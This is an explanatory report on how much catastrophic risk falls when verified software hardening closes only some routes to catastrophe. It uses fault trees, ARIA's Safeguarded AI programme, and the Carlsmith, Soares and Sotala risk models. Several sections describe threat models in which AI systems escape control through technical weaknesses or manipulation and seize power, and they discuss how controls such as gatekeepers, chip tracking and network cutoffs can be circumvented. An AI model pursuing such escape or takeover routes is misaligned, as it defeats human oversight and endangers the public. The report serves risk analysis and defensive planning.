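# How much risk falls when only some routes to catastrophe are closed

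## What it means to close a route to catastrophe

Verified hardening means making a system resistant to attack and proving mathematically that it has stated security properties. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to critical software, such as the programs that run power grids and water supplies, so that hostile people, states or AI systems cannot break in. But there are also ways to cause a catastrophe without breaking into software, and hardening software does not block them.

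Suppose breaking into computers became impossible. Someone who wanted to kill a very large number of people could still try to do it with an engineered pathogen, or by deceiving people who legitimately control something dangerous. How much safer the world would be depends on who is trying to do the harm and how hard it would be for them to try another way.

In this report, a route is a set of steps that together are enough to cause the catastrophe, but are not enough if any one of them fails. A defender can therefore close a route by making one of its steps impossible, or nearly so, under stated assumptions. Routes that don't require that step stay open. The residual risk is the risk that remains after a defender closes some routes.

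### A proof about a small program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must and must not do.

Suppose a program has a hundred slots of memory, numbered 0 to 99. A user sends it a whole number *i* and a value, and the program stores the value in slot *i*. The memory after slot 99 holds something else, perhaps the code that checks passwords. If the program writes past slot 99, a clever user can overwrite the password check and get past it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is one of the oldest ways to break into a computer.

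The specification could require that, for every number *i* a user can send, the program writes only to slots 0 to 99. The programmer adds a check so that the program writes if *i* is at least 0 and at most 99, and otherwise refuses. The proof has two cases. If *i* is in the range, the program writes to slot *i*, which the specification permits. If *i* is outside the range, the program writes nothing, which the specification also permits. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds even for inputs that nobody would think of trying.

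Now suppose the programmer slipped and wrote "at most 100". Exactly one input is dangerous. If *i* is a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a thousand random tests have roughly a 1 in 4.3 million chance of hitting the bad one. The proof breaks down immediately, because the first case now includes slot 100. (A good tester would try 100 anyway, since errors collect at boundaries. Large programs have a great many boundaries, and testers don't know where all of them are.)

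Proofs about real programs are much longer. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Most of that labour went into finding the proof. A small program can check a finished proof mechanically, and its result doesn't depend on who found the proof. ARIA therefore expects AI to make verification much less laborious, since an untrusted AI can search for the proof as long as people trust the checker. They also have to trust the specification, because a proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

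### Accidents and adversaries

How often the faulty program fails depends on who sends the numbers. If ordinary users send them with no particular purpose, the number 100 turns up at some rate. An engineer can estimate that rate by watching the program for a while, and may decide that it is low enough to accept. Harm of this kind is accidental, because nobody is looking for a way to cause it. An adversary reads the code, finds the mistake and sends 100 on the first attempt. The share of dangerous inputs is still one in 4.3 billion, but it no longer indicates how often the program will fail.

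The adversary may be a person, a state, or an AI system pursuing something its operators do not want. These adversaries differ a great deal in means and patience, but they all search for a route that works.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a safety estimate can fail when people adapt to a system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, even if they mean no harm. When people are actively trying to break a system, problems appear sooner. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested over several months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude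 that testing is likely to be inadequate in adversarial settings, because the attacker may be better than the testers at finding the dangerous input.

A proof resolves this worry for the program it covers, but an adversary has no reason to search only that program. Fixing a power grid's software doesn't make a storm more likely to cut the power, but it may well lead a saboteur who can no longer attack the software to look for a weakness elsewhere.

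### Proof as a basis for safe AI

Resting AI safety on proof is much more ambitious than fixing buffer overflows. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a strong version of this idea. They want advanced AI to run only as code that comes with a proof that it meets human requirements, on hardware that won't run anything else. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

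Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. They accept that plenty of unproved software could still be safe, because a proof can exist without anyone having found it. But they argue that users cannot tell such software apart from unsafe software, and that an adversary can fake reassuring evidence but not a proof of something false.

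They illustrate how much such a scheme would cover with a bioterrorism scenario in which a group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and then spreads its message with automated social media accounts. They say provably safe infrastructure could stop this "at every stage", because the design software, AI chips, chip factories, DNA synthesis machines, drones and social media platforms would each require a proof before doing anything.

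These checks reduce risk by very different amounts. The social media campaign comes after the attack, so blocking it saves nobody. The check on drones stops only the version of the plot that needs them, because a group that loses its drones can look for another way to release the virus. A check on DNA synthesis does more, provided every synthesis machine has it and nobody can make the virus without such a machine. The checks on chips and chip factories apply most widely, because they affect any plot that depends on running a powerful AI.

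Dalrymple and colleagues describe a general framework with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. The specification in the buffer overflow example was about the program's own memory, so verifying it hardly required a world model. Verifying "Never cause a human to be harmed" does require one, because the harm happens outside the program.

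The difficulty lies in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. Biology is also hard to model. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not tell you whether a given molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. For human behaviour, they propose that the model list a whole set of things a person might do, rather than predict which one, and that the guarantee hold for all of them. This is sound, but if the set includes everything that a skilfully deceived person might do, a verifier may have to reject many useful actions along with the dangerous ones.

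Both papers therefore also make a more modest proposal, which is to prove things where good models already exist. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to write a specification that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time. They expect such partial successes to be useful even if the grander plans fail, and they think the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to hacking may be one of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk today.

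These targets are feasible because they are narrow. A synthesiser can compare an order against a list of forbidden sequences without any model of the human body, but this check would not show whether an unfamiliar sequence would make people ill. Likewise, in the credentials example, if an employee believes a caller's story and reads out his password, the caller logs in with valid credentials and the specification still holds. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. To guard against this, they would take the most dangerous decisions away from small groups of people and have secure hardware enforce precise conditions instead, which goes well beyond a proof about existing software.

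### ARIA's change of direction

The funder ARIA has moved from the ambitious proposal towards the modest one, and has published its reasons. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, at first directed ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies an AI's output before letting it take effect. An archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page offered £18m to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for this.

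ARIA dropped that competition in 2025. In a November interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the £18m was meant to buy would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the open internet.

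Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the rest in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She reports that the £18m went to the tooling work. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme is concentrating on societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives another reason. The programme had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, which proved false.

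That last reason changes what the proofs are for. If everybody used a gatekeeper, it would obstruct every plot that needs a powerful AI, whether through software, biology or persuasion. But it does nothing about an AI that somebody runs without one. Once such systems are openly available, defenders have to protect each kind of target separately, and a verified firewall protects only one kind. The modest proposal always raised the question of partial coverage, but moving away from gatekeepers makes it pressing.

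In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks of building and proving, one week in which a separate team tries to break the result, and one week of review. ARIA is now funding eight such projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

### Four routes

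In an invented example, an adversary wants to cause a catastrophe that kills a large part of a country's population. There are four routes to it, and any one is enough by itself.

- **Software intrusion.** The adversary breaks into the computers that control electricity and water, and keeps both shut down.
- **An engineered pathogen.** The adversary makes one and releases it.
- **Recruiting or deceiving people.** The adversary bribes, blackmails, persuades or tricks staff who have valid access to the electricity and water systems.
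- **An unlisted route.** The country's planners have a threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with what means. This route is missing from it because nobody thought of it.

The invented government pays for verified hardening of its control systems, which completely closes the first route. Assume that none of the other three routes involves a break-in, so the hardening leaves them unchanged. How much has the total risk of catastrophe fallen?

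Governments face a version of this choice. In October 2026, the British government announced a further £120m for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, and £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Whether further money should go to software or biology depends partly on how much closing one route reduces the risk while the other stays open.

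There are two opposing intuitions about how much risk falls when only some routes are closed. One is that closing some routes is pointless if another stays open, because the adversary will use it. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a well-known lock-picker as saying "Security is only as good as its weakest link", although they use the quote to argue for proving the hardware secure as well. The other intuition is that each closed route removes its share of the risk, so if a third of the danger in the invented country came through software, closing that route would remove a third of the danger.

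Both intuitions appear in ARIA's call for proposals. The call reflects the first when it observes that defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of flaws. It then estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year and that 30–40% of this comes from "pure cyber" attacks, which work through the behaviour of code alone and do not rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier. It concludes that a robust defence against pure cyber attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. This relies on the second intuition, because it assumes that attackers who lost their software flaws would give up. If they all turned to phishing and did equally well, the defence would save nothing. In a footnote, ARIA makes the more careful claim that shrinking the pure cyber part would let defenders concentrate their limited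 resources and would raise the overall cost of a successful attack. The call does not estimate how many attackers the higher cost would stop.

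## Catastrophes that need every step and catastrophes that need any one route

ARIA's trillion-pound saving depends on whether attackers need software flaws or merely prefer them. A threat model can make this difference precise. In a conjunctive model, the catastrophe needs all of several conditions, so a defender can stop it by preventing any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the catastrophe can still happen unless the defender prevents them all.

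The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how these definitions limit the probabilities. A catastrophe that needs all its conditions is at most as likely as the least likely condition, and a catastrophe that needs only one is at least as likely as the most likely condition. So if one condition of a disjunctive catastrophe has a 10% chance, removing the others cannot bring the risk below 10%.

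Most real catastrophes can happen by any one of several routes, and each route requires all of its steps.

### Trees of AND and OR

Engineers draw these mixtures as fault trees. The failure they want to avoid goes at the top, and its causes go on branches below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to analyse a ballistic missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues in 1981.

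Engineers devised fault trees for parts that break by themselves, and security researchers adapted them to attackers. Weiss proposed the first threat tree, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). The security expert Bruce Schneier then presented the idea to programmers in *Attack Trees* (1999), using a safe as his example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for somebody to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop. The thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so the tree joins those two steps with an AND.

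Schneier's trees can also include costs. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the thief has to pay for all of them, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because hiring thugs and threatening somebody is now cheaper than the bribe.

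Defenders can also strengthen a branch that nobody would have attacked. People who used PGP, an email encryption program, worried about the length of their encryption keys. Schneier's tree for PGP includes much easier ways to read somebody's email, such as recording what they type, which a longer key doesn't prevent.

In a small mixed case, a disaster happens if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 holds. The three conditions are independent.

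```
Disaster: any one of
├── all of
│   ├── C1   (chance 0.5)
│   └── C2   (chance 0.4)
└── C3       (chance 0.1)
```

C1 and C2 both hold with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The disaster is avoided only if that route and C3 both fail, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. So the risk is 0.28.

| What the defender prevents | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.28 |
| C1 | 0.10 |
| C2 | 0.10 |
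| C1 and C2 | 0.10 |
| C3 | 0.20 |
| C1 and C3 | 0 |

Preventing C1 removes almost two thirds of the risk, and preventing C3 removes less than a third. Once C1 is prevented, spending money on C2 doesn't reduce the risk further, because the route they share is already closed. If the defender can only make the conditions less likely, a second imperfect barrier on the same route is still worth having. Halving the probability of C1 lowers the risk to 0.19, and halving the probability of C2 as well lowers it to 0.145.

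All of this assumes that C3 stays at 0.1 whatever happens to C1, which is often wrong when an adversary can switch routes.

### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known conjunctive model of AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He split the question into six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

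| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
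| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and Carlsmith had raised his total to over 10% by May 2022. Even in 2021, his low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The structure has lasted better, and philosophers still argue about it.

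Carlsmith wanted people to be able to see where they disagreed, and a chain makes that easier. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists critics who each reject a different link. Some doubt that anyone could build such powerful systems by 2070, and others doubt that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself disputes the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that money is too, and that most people who want money don't rob banks, because they care about other things. The conclusion follows only if an AI would want power so much that it would accept disempowering humanity to get it. A critic who is right about any one link has refuted the argument, although other arguments for the same conclusion may survive.

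If the chain is right, defenders could also remove this risk by making any one condition impossible, or halve it by halving the probability of any one condition. Verified hardening would act mainly on the fifth condition, since an AI that can't break into anything has a harder time disempowering humanity. If hardening cut that condition's probability from 40% to 20%, the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%.

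But the chain doesn't show whether hardening would halve the figure. An AI might disempower people by hacking, by making a pathogen or by persuasion. Any one of these would satisfy the fifth condition, which has a single probability covering them all. If the AI could manage equally well without hacking, the 40% would hardly change.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks it is wrong to treat AI catastrophe as a chain in which every step must happen. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he responded to people who thought he was predicting an oddly specific disaster, and argued that survival is the more specific outcome. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI alone at over 90% in our lifetimes.

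His reasons come in three groups. First, a careful developer needs enough time, so either no rival can be close behind or all the rivals must be careful too. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, largely without a finished system to study. Third, the organisation that develops the technology first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology. If survival requires all of these, any one failure is enough to cause ruin.

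Soares concedes that some items can stand in for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also concedes that the items are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He doesn't find this comforting, because he thinks the response to COVID showed how little competence there is.

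The commenter titotal pointed out a missing premise. A failure on Soares's list produces a dangerous AI, but ruin follows only if that AI then defeats everyone else. This adds an AND to the tree above all the ways of failing. Verified hardening would help at this step, if it helps at all, because it makes an AI's victory less likely without making its developers more careful.

Carlsmith's and Soares's risk estimates differ mostly because of their beliefs about AI, and less because of the structure of their models. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened his argument to three conditions, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also required all three conditions to hold, but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total risk of about 77%. He thought even this a bit low, partly because some catastrophes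 wouldn't meet all three conditions.

Their one disagreement about structure is over how much a single success would achieve. If AI systems that don't seek power turned out to be easy to build, Carlsmith's third condition would fail, which would remove most of the risk he describes. On Soares's list, the developers would still have to recognise the solution and use it, and everyone else would have to avoid releasing something worse. Carlsmith partly accepts this. He writes that his estimate is a lower bound because catastrophe can happen without all six conditions, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

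### Sotala's alternative routes to power

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that blocking one pathway to AI catastrophe isn't enough, since each could be sufficient by itself. He was answering critics who said that such a catastrophe needed a long series of unlikely events. His later chapter, which he summarises in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists the alternative pathways. He covered several because people who concentrate on one scenario tend to miss the others, and because a single detailed scenario invites the fair objection that it is too specific to be likely.

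Sotala points out that an AI needs only the abilities that matter for doing great damage, whereas most discussion at the time was about an AI that becomes better than humans at everything, escapes and takes over. He lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else", which are almost exactly the four routes in the invented country. AI systems can also become powerful in other ways, such as when companies and governments gradually give them more to run.

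The AI also has to be able to act. It might escape through a technical weakness or by manipulating somebody. Its owners might release it for profit, out of desperation, or because they trust it. Or it might stay confined and only give advice, which everyone follows because it has never been wrong.

Sotala's summary table combines AND and OR conditions, although he calls his scenarios disjunctive. An AI needs both a source of power and a way to act, and the table lists alternatives for each. Counting the most specific entries gives nine sources of power and nine ways to act, or 81 pairs. Perfectly secure software would remove two entries, cyberwarfare from one list and escape through a technical weakness from the other, leaving 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. The count doesn't measure probability, since some pairs make little sense and others may be far more likely than the rest. But it shows that removing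 one item from each of two lists can leave most of the combinations in place.

### One story written two ways

The words "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" are clear only when we know which event they describe. In the small mixed case, disaster needs either both C1 and C2, or C3. Safety needs C3 to fail and at least one of C1 and C2 to fail. These descriptions are equivalent, and they give probabilities of 0.28 for disaster and 0.72 for safety. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the general procedure for converting one description into the other, which is to swap the ANDs and ORs and replace every failure with its absence.

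Carlsmith rewrote his own argument this way, so that humanity is safe if any one of six things goes well. The chance of avoiding this catastrophe comes to about 95%. The rewriting didn't change the risk, but it made safety look like the outcome with many routes to it.

Soares isn't rewriting Carlsmith in this way, because no rewording can turn "ruin needs all of these failures" into "ruin needs only one of these failures". To find out which is true, one has to ask, for each item, whether people would be safe if it went well and everything else went badly. If they would be, the item belongs under an AND in the tree of ruin.

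The number of routes also depends on how much detail the analysis includes. "The adversary gets into the control room" can be one step, or it can be split into a stolen pass, a bribed guard and a broken window, any of which would be enough. If the analysis stops at the single step, the chain has few alternatives. Listing every window appears to add an enormous number of routes, even though one good lock on the control room door would close all of them.

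### Misjudged chains and misjudged alternatives

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a number that is much too small. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance, about the same as flipping six heads in a row. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the case in *The multiple stage fallacy* as an example of a general mistake.

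Silver's reasoning for the 2% figure wrongly implied that Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four. Anyone who had watched him pass four would have learned that they had misjudged him. A low figure may still have been reasonable in advance, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's remedy, which is to estimate the probability of each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

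Correlation between safeguards can greatly increase the chance that they all fail. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%. Now suppose the people in charge are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing under competent people and a 90% chance under incompetent ones, so its overall chance of failing is still 50%. But the chance that all three fail is now 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%, almost three times as high. Multiplying each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, produces the same result. Those chances are 50% for the first, 82% for the second and 89% for the third.

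If the catastrophe needed only one safeguard to fail, the same correlation would instead lower the risk. The probability of catastrophe would be 63.5%, rather than the 87.5% calculated by treating the safeguards as independent. This is why Soares has to concede that survival is more likely than his list suggests.

Carlsmith's estimates were conditional from the start, so he didn't make the simplest version of this mistake. He still worried that he hadn't fully imagined the earlier conditions coming true, and that people's reluctance to write down very high probabilities makes every extra condition lower the total. He checked his estimate with a three-condition version, which gave the same 5%, but he admits he was already used to his original numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence. He also defends long chains because some events need many things to happen, and an argument with only one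 or two premises can hide this.

Adding the probabilities of separate routes can give a total that is much too high. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1. The sum is 1, which would make failure certain, but the correct probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The sum is too high because it counts cases where several routes occur together more than once. The error is small when each route is very unlikely. With ten independent routes at 0.001 each, the sum is 0.01 and the correct probability is about 0.00996.

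Routes overlap more when they share a cause. If a single cause always produced all ten, and none happened without it, the risk would be only 0.1. Sotala warns that his scenarios overlap in this way. A surplus of powerful computers could help AI systems design faster hardware, which could help them design better AI. Adding the probabilities of these three scenarios would count much of the same risk three times.

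Even when routes can't overlap, adding up their estimated probabilities can be misleading. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly overestimating each of many such routes can greatly inflate the total. Twenty routes at 1% each add up to 20%, but at 3% each they add up to 60%, and few people have a firm sense of the difference between 1% and 3%. In practice, people rarely do the sum, and instead say that the case is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

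Unaided judgement tends to err in the opposite direction from both of these calculations. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between bets on single events and bets on combinations. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

- draw a red marble from a bag in which half are red (chance 0.50);
- draw red seven times running, putting the marble back each time, from a bag in which 90% are red (0.48);
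- draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (0.52).

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. They chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little, here either down from 90% or up from 10%. Tversky and Kahneman thought this made people too confident that plans with many stages would succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, in which any of many parts can fail.

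The differences between the bets were small, and the participants knew every probability and possible outcome, which is never true of a real catastrophe. So the experiment shows the direction of a bias but not how large it would be for a government judging its own defences. A minister who considers each route separately and finds each unlikely will probably underestimate the total danger, while an analyst who lists the routes and adds their probabilities may overestimate it. The best protection against both errors is to draw the tree and look for causes that appear on more than one branch.

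### Steps that several routes share

When a step appears on several branches, a defender can close several routes for the price of one. The invented country's planners might fill in the steps like this:

```
Catastrophe: any one of
├── Software intrusion: all of
│   ├── break into the control systems
│   └── keep electricity and water off for months
├── Engineered pathogen: all of
│   ├── obtain the DNA
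│   ├── make the pathogen
│   └── release it
├── Recruiting or deceiving people: all of
│   ├── win over or trick staff who have valid access
│   └── keep electricity and water off for months
└── Unlisted route: steps unknown
```

The verified hardening closes the first route by preventing the break-in. The government could instead have bought spare equipment and trained engineers to run the pumps and power stations by hand, so that nobody could keep them off for months. That would also prevent one step, but it would close two routes, because hackers and saboteurs with valid passwords both need a long shutdown.

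A blocking set is a set of steps whose prevention stops every route, so it must include at least one step from each. For the three listed routes, a long shutdown and obtaining the DNA together form a blocking set. If a single step were necessary on every route, preventing it would stop the catastrophe, even if it were only one of a hundred steps.

The engineering terms for routes and blocking sets sound reversed. A route corresponds to a minimal "cut set", a set of failures that together bring the system down, none of which can be left out. A blocking set corresponds to a "path set", a group of parts that keeps the system running as long as none of them fails.

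Ruijters and Stoelinga's main example is a computer with two processors, three memory units, one power supply and one bus, which connects the parts. The computer fails if the bus fails, the power supply fails, both processors fail, or any two memory units fail. Since there are three possible pairs of memory units, there are six routes to failure. Keeping the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory units working would close all six, so those five parts form a blocking set. But a failure counts only while somebody is using the computer, since engineers can make repairs in scheduled downtime. Being in use is therefore a step on all six routes, and blocking that step alone would close them all. Never switching the computer on would do this, but it would also make the computer useless. A shared step is a good one to block only if people can do without it.

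Shared steps can also help the attacker. The example computer has two processors so that it can survive the loss of one, but both depend on the same power supply. If the chance of losing power is 10%, the chance of losing both processors that way is also 10%, but someone who treated the power loss as two separate events would calculate 1%. Ruijters and Stoelinga add that no automated method can find common causes that are missing from the tree, such as a manufacturing defect in both a part and its spare, so experts have to look for them.

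A blocking set covers every route in the threat model, but it may not cover an unlisted one. Nobody knows the steps of an unlisted route, so the planners can't say whether a long shutdown or a DNA order is one of them. The set blocks such a route only by luck, or because the chosen step is so general that almost any plot would need it. This is a reason to prefer general steps when the costs are similar.

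### Three candidates for a shared step

Policymakers often propose controls on synthetic DNA, network access and computing power. For each one, it helps to ask which routes go around it.

Many different plots to build a pathogen might involve ordering DNA, so screening those orders against a list of forbidden sequences could obstruct all of them. But somebody can avoid screening by designing a sequence that isn't on the list, finding a company that doesn't screen, making the DNA without a company, or starting from an existing sample. In the invented tree, obtaining the DNA is a step on one of four routes, and screening fully closes that route only if all these ways of avoiding it are closed too.

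Cutting network access obstructs more routes, though how many depends on the adversary. A human saboteur can meet an employee in a bar, and an employee who works at the power station doesn't need the internet to reach the controls. An AI has neither option at the start. Soares notes that with only an internet connection, one can obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks, including making genetic material, without meeting anybody. For an AI that can act only through a network, cutting the connection would obstruct all three listed routes at once. Sotala's chapter describes ways around this. The AI's owners may connect it because that is profitable, or it may persuade the people who read its advice to act for it. Permanent disconnection would also remove much of the AI's usefulness.

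Computing power is the most ambitious candidate for a shared step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium, a physical material that governments could track to limit nuclear weapons. It recommends that states keep track of where the chips are, stop smuggling, and add features that report a chip's location. Any plot that needs a very capable AI needs computing power to run it, so in principle this step is common to plots involving pathogens, hacking or persuasion, and to many that nobody has listed.

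Their own plan shows that chips alone are not a blocking set. It also calls for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, because a thief who has them can skip the enormous computation that produced them. And it calls for AI companies to detect malicious customers, who don't need their own chips because they use the company's. Two other gaps are harder to fill. Chip controls don't affect plots that don't need advanced AI, and they don't take away the large numbers of chips that some states legitimately own. For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage instead.

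Controls of this kind may also make other routes to catastrophe more likely. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies makes misuse by outsiders harder, but it may increase the danger that those few gain too much power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this conflict as control against distribution. A tree with fixed probabilities can't represent it, because preventing one step in the tree doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

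Several routes to catastrophe may share the step of breaking into software, which would make verified hardening worth more than the invented example suggests. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith wrote that he found it harder to tell a convincing story in which an AI gains overwhelming power through persuasion, economic success or captured weapons without unlimited hacking ability. To blackmail an official, for instance, an AI first needs to find a secret, and many secrets are on computers. If other routes often rely on hacking in this way, secure software would close one route and leave several others open, but to fewer adversaries.

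Soares was less impressed. He thought that hacking, biotechnology, molecular machines, direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered tricks of physics were together easily enough for a catastrophe. Carlsmith had already granted that things nobody can think of right now might be the largest category.

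## How far risk falls when nobody chooses the route

Suppose four groups threaten the invented country, and each knows how to use only one of the four routes, a different one for each group. If the government closes a group's route, that group gives up and the others carry on as before. Real adversaries often switch routes, but it is easiest to start by assuming that closing one route doesn't change the chance of catastrophe through the others. This assumption also suits many accidents.

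Let pᵢ be the chance that route *i* succeeds in the next ten years. Assume for now that the routes are independent, so that knowing what happened on one route would not help anyone predict another. The country escapes only if every open route fails, and route *i* fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. For *n* open routes, this gives:

```
total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)
```

Closing route *i* removes its factor from the product. If Q is the chance that all the other open routes fail, the closure lowers the risk from 1 − (1 − pᵢ)Q to 1 − Q, a drop of pᵢ × Q. A closure therefore prevents a catastrophe only when that route would have succeeded and all the others would have failed.

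### The same closures at low and high risk

Suppose the chances are 0.10 for software, 0.06 for the pathogen, 0.04 for recruiting or deceiving people, and 0.05 for the unlisted route. The country escapes with probability 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.772, so the total risk is 0.228. In a second case, the chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, in the same order. The table shows the total risk in each case as the government closes the three listed routes in turn.

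| Routes closed | Risk with the low chances | Risk with the high chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.228 | 0.997 |
| Software | 0.143 | 0.97 |
| Software and pathogen | 0.088 | 0.85 |
| Software, pathogen and people | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With the low chances, closing the software route lowers the risk by 0.086, a little less than the route's own 0.10, because another group would sometimes have succeeded anyway. If the other routes together have less than a 10% chance of succeeding, closing a route lowers the risk by at least 90% of that route's own chance. The intuition that each closure removes its share is therefore nearly right when risk is low.

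With the high chances, closing the software route lowers the risk by only 0.027, although that route had a 90% chance of succeeding. In most of the cases where it would have succeeded, another route would have succeeded too. The next two closures lower the risk by 0.12 and 0.35. The first reduction is small because several routes were each enough to cause the catastrophe. This resembles the opposite intuition, that closing some routes is pointless while others stay open, even though no adversary has switched routes here.

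The credit each closure gets for reducing risk depends on the order. If the government closed the software route after the other three, that closure would reduce the risk from 0.9 to zero. But it multiplies the chance of escape by ten whether it comes first (from 0.3% to 3%) or last (from 10% to 100%). A government that will stop after one closure therefore gains little, but one that intends to close several routes needs the first closure to make the later ones worthwhile. It should matter very much to an agency that funds only software security whether anyone else is working on pathogens.

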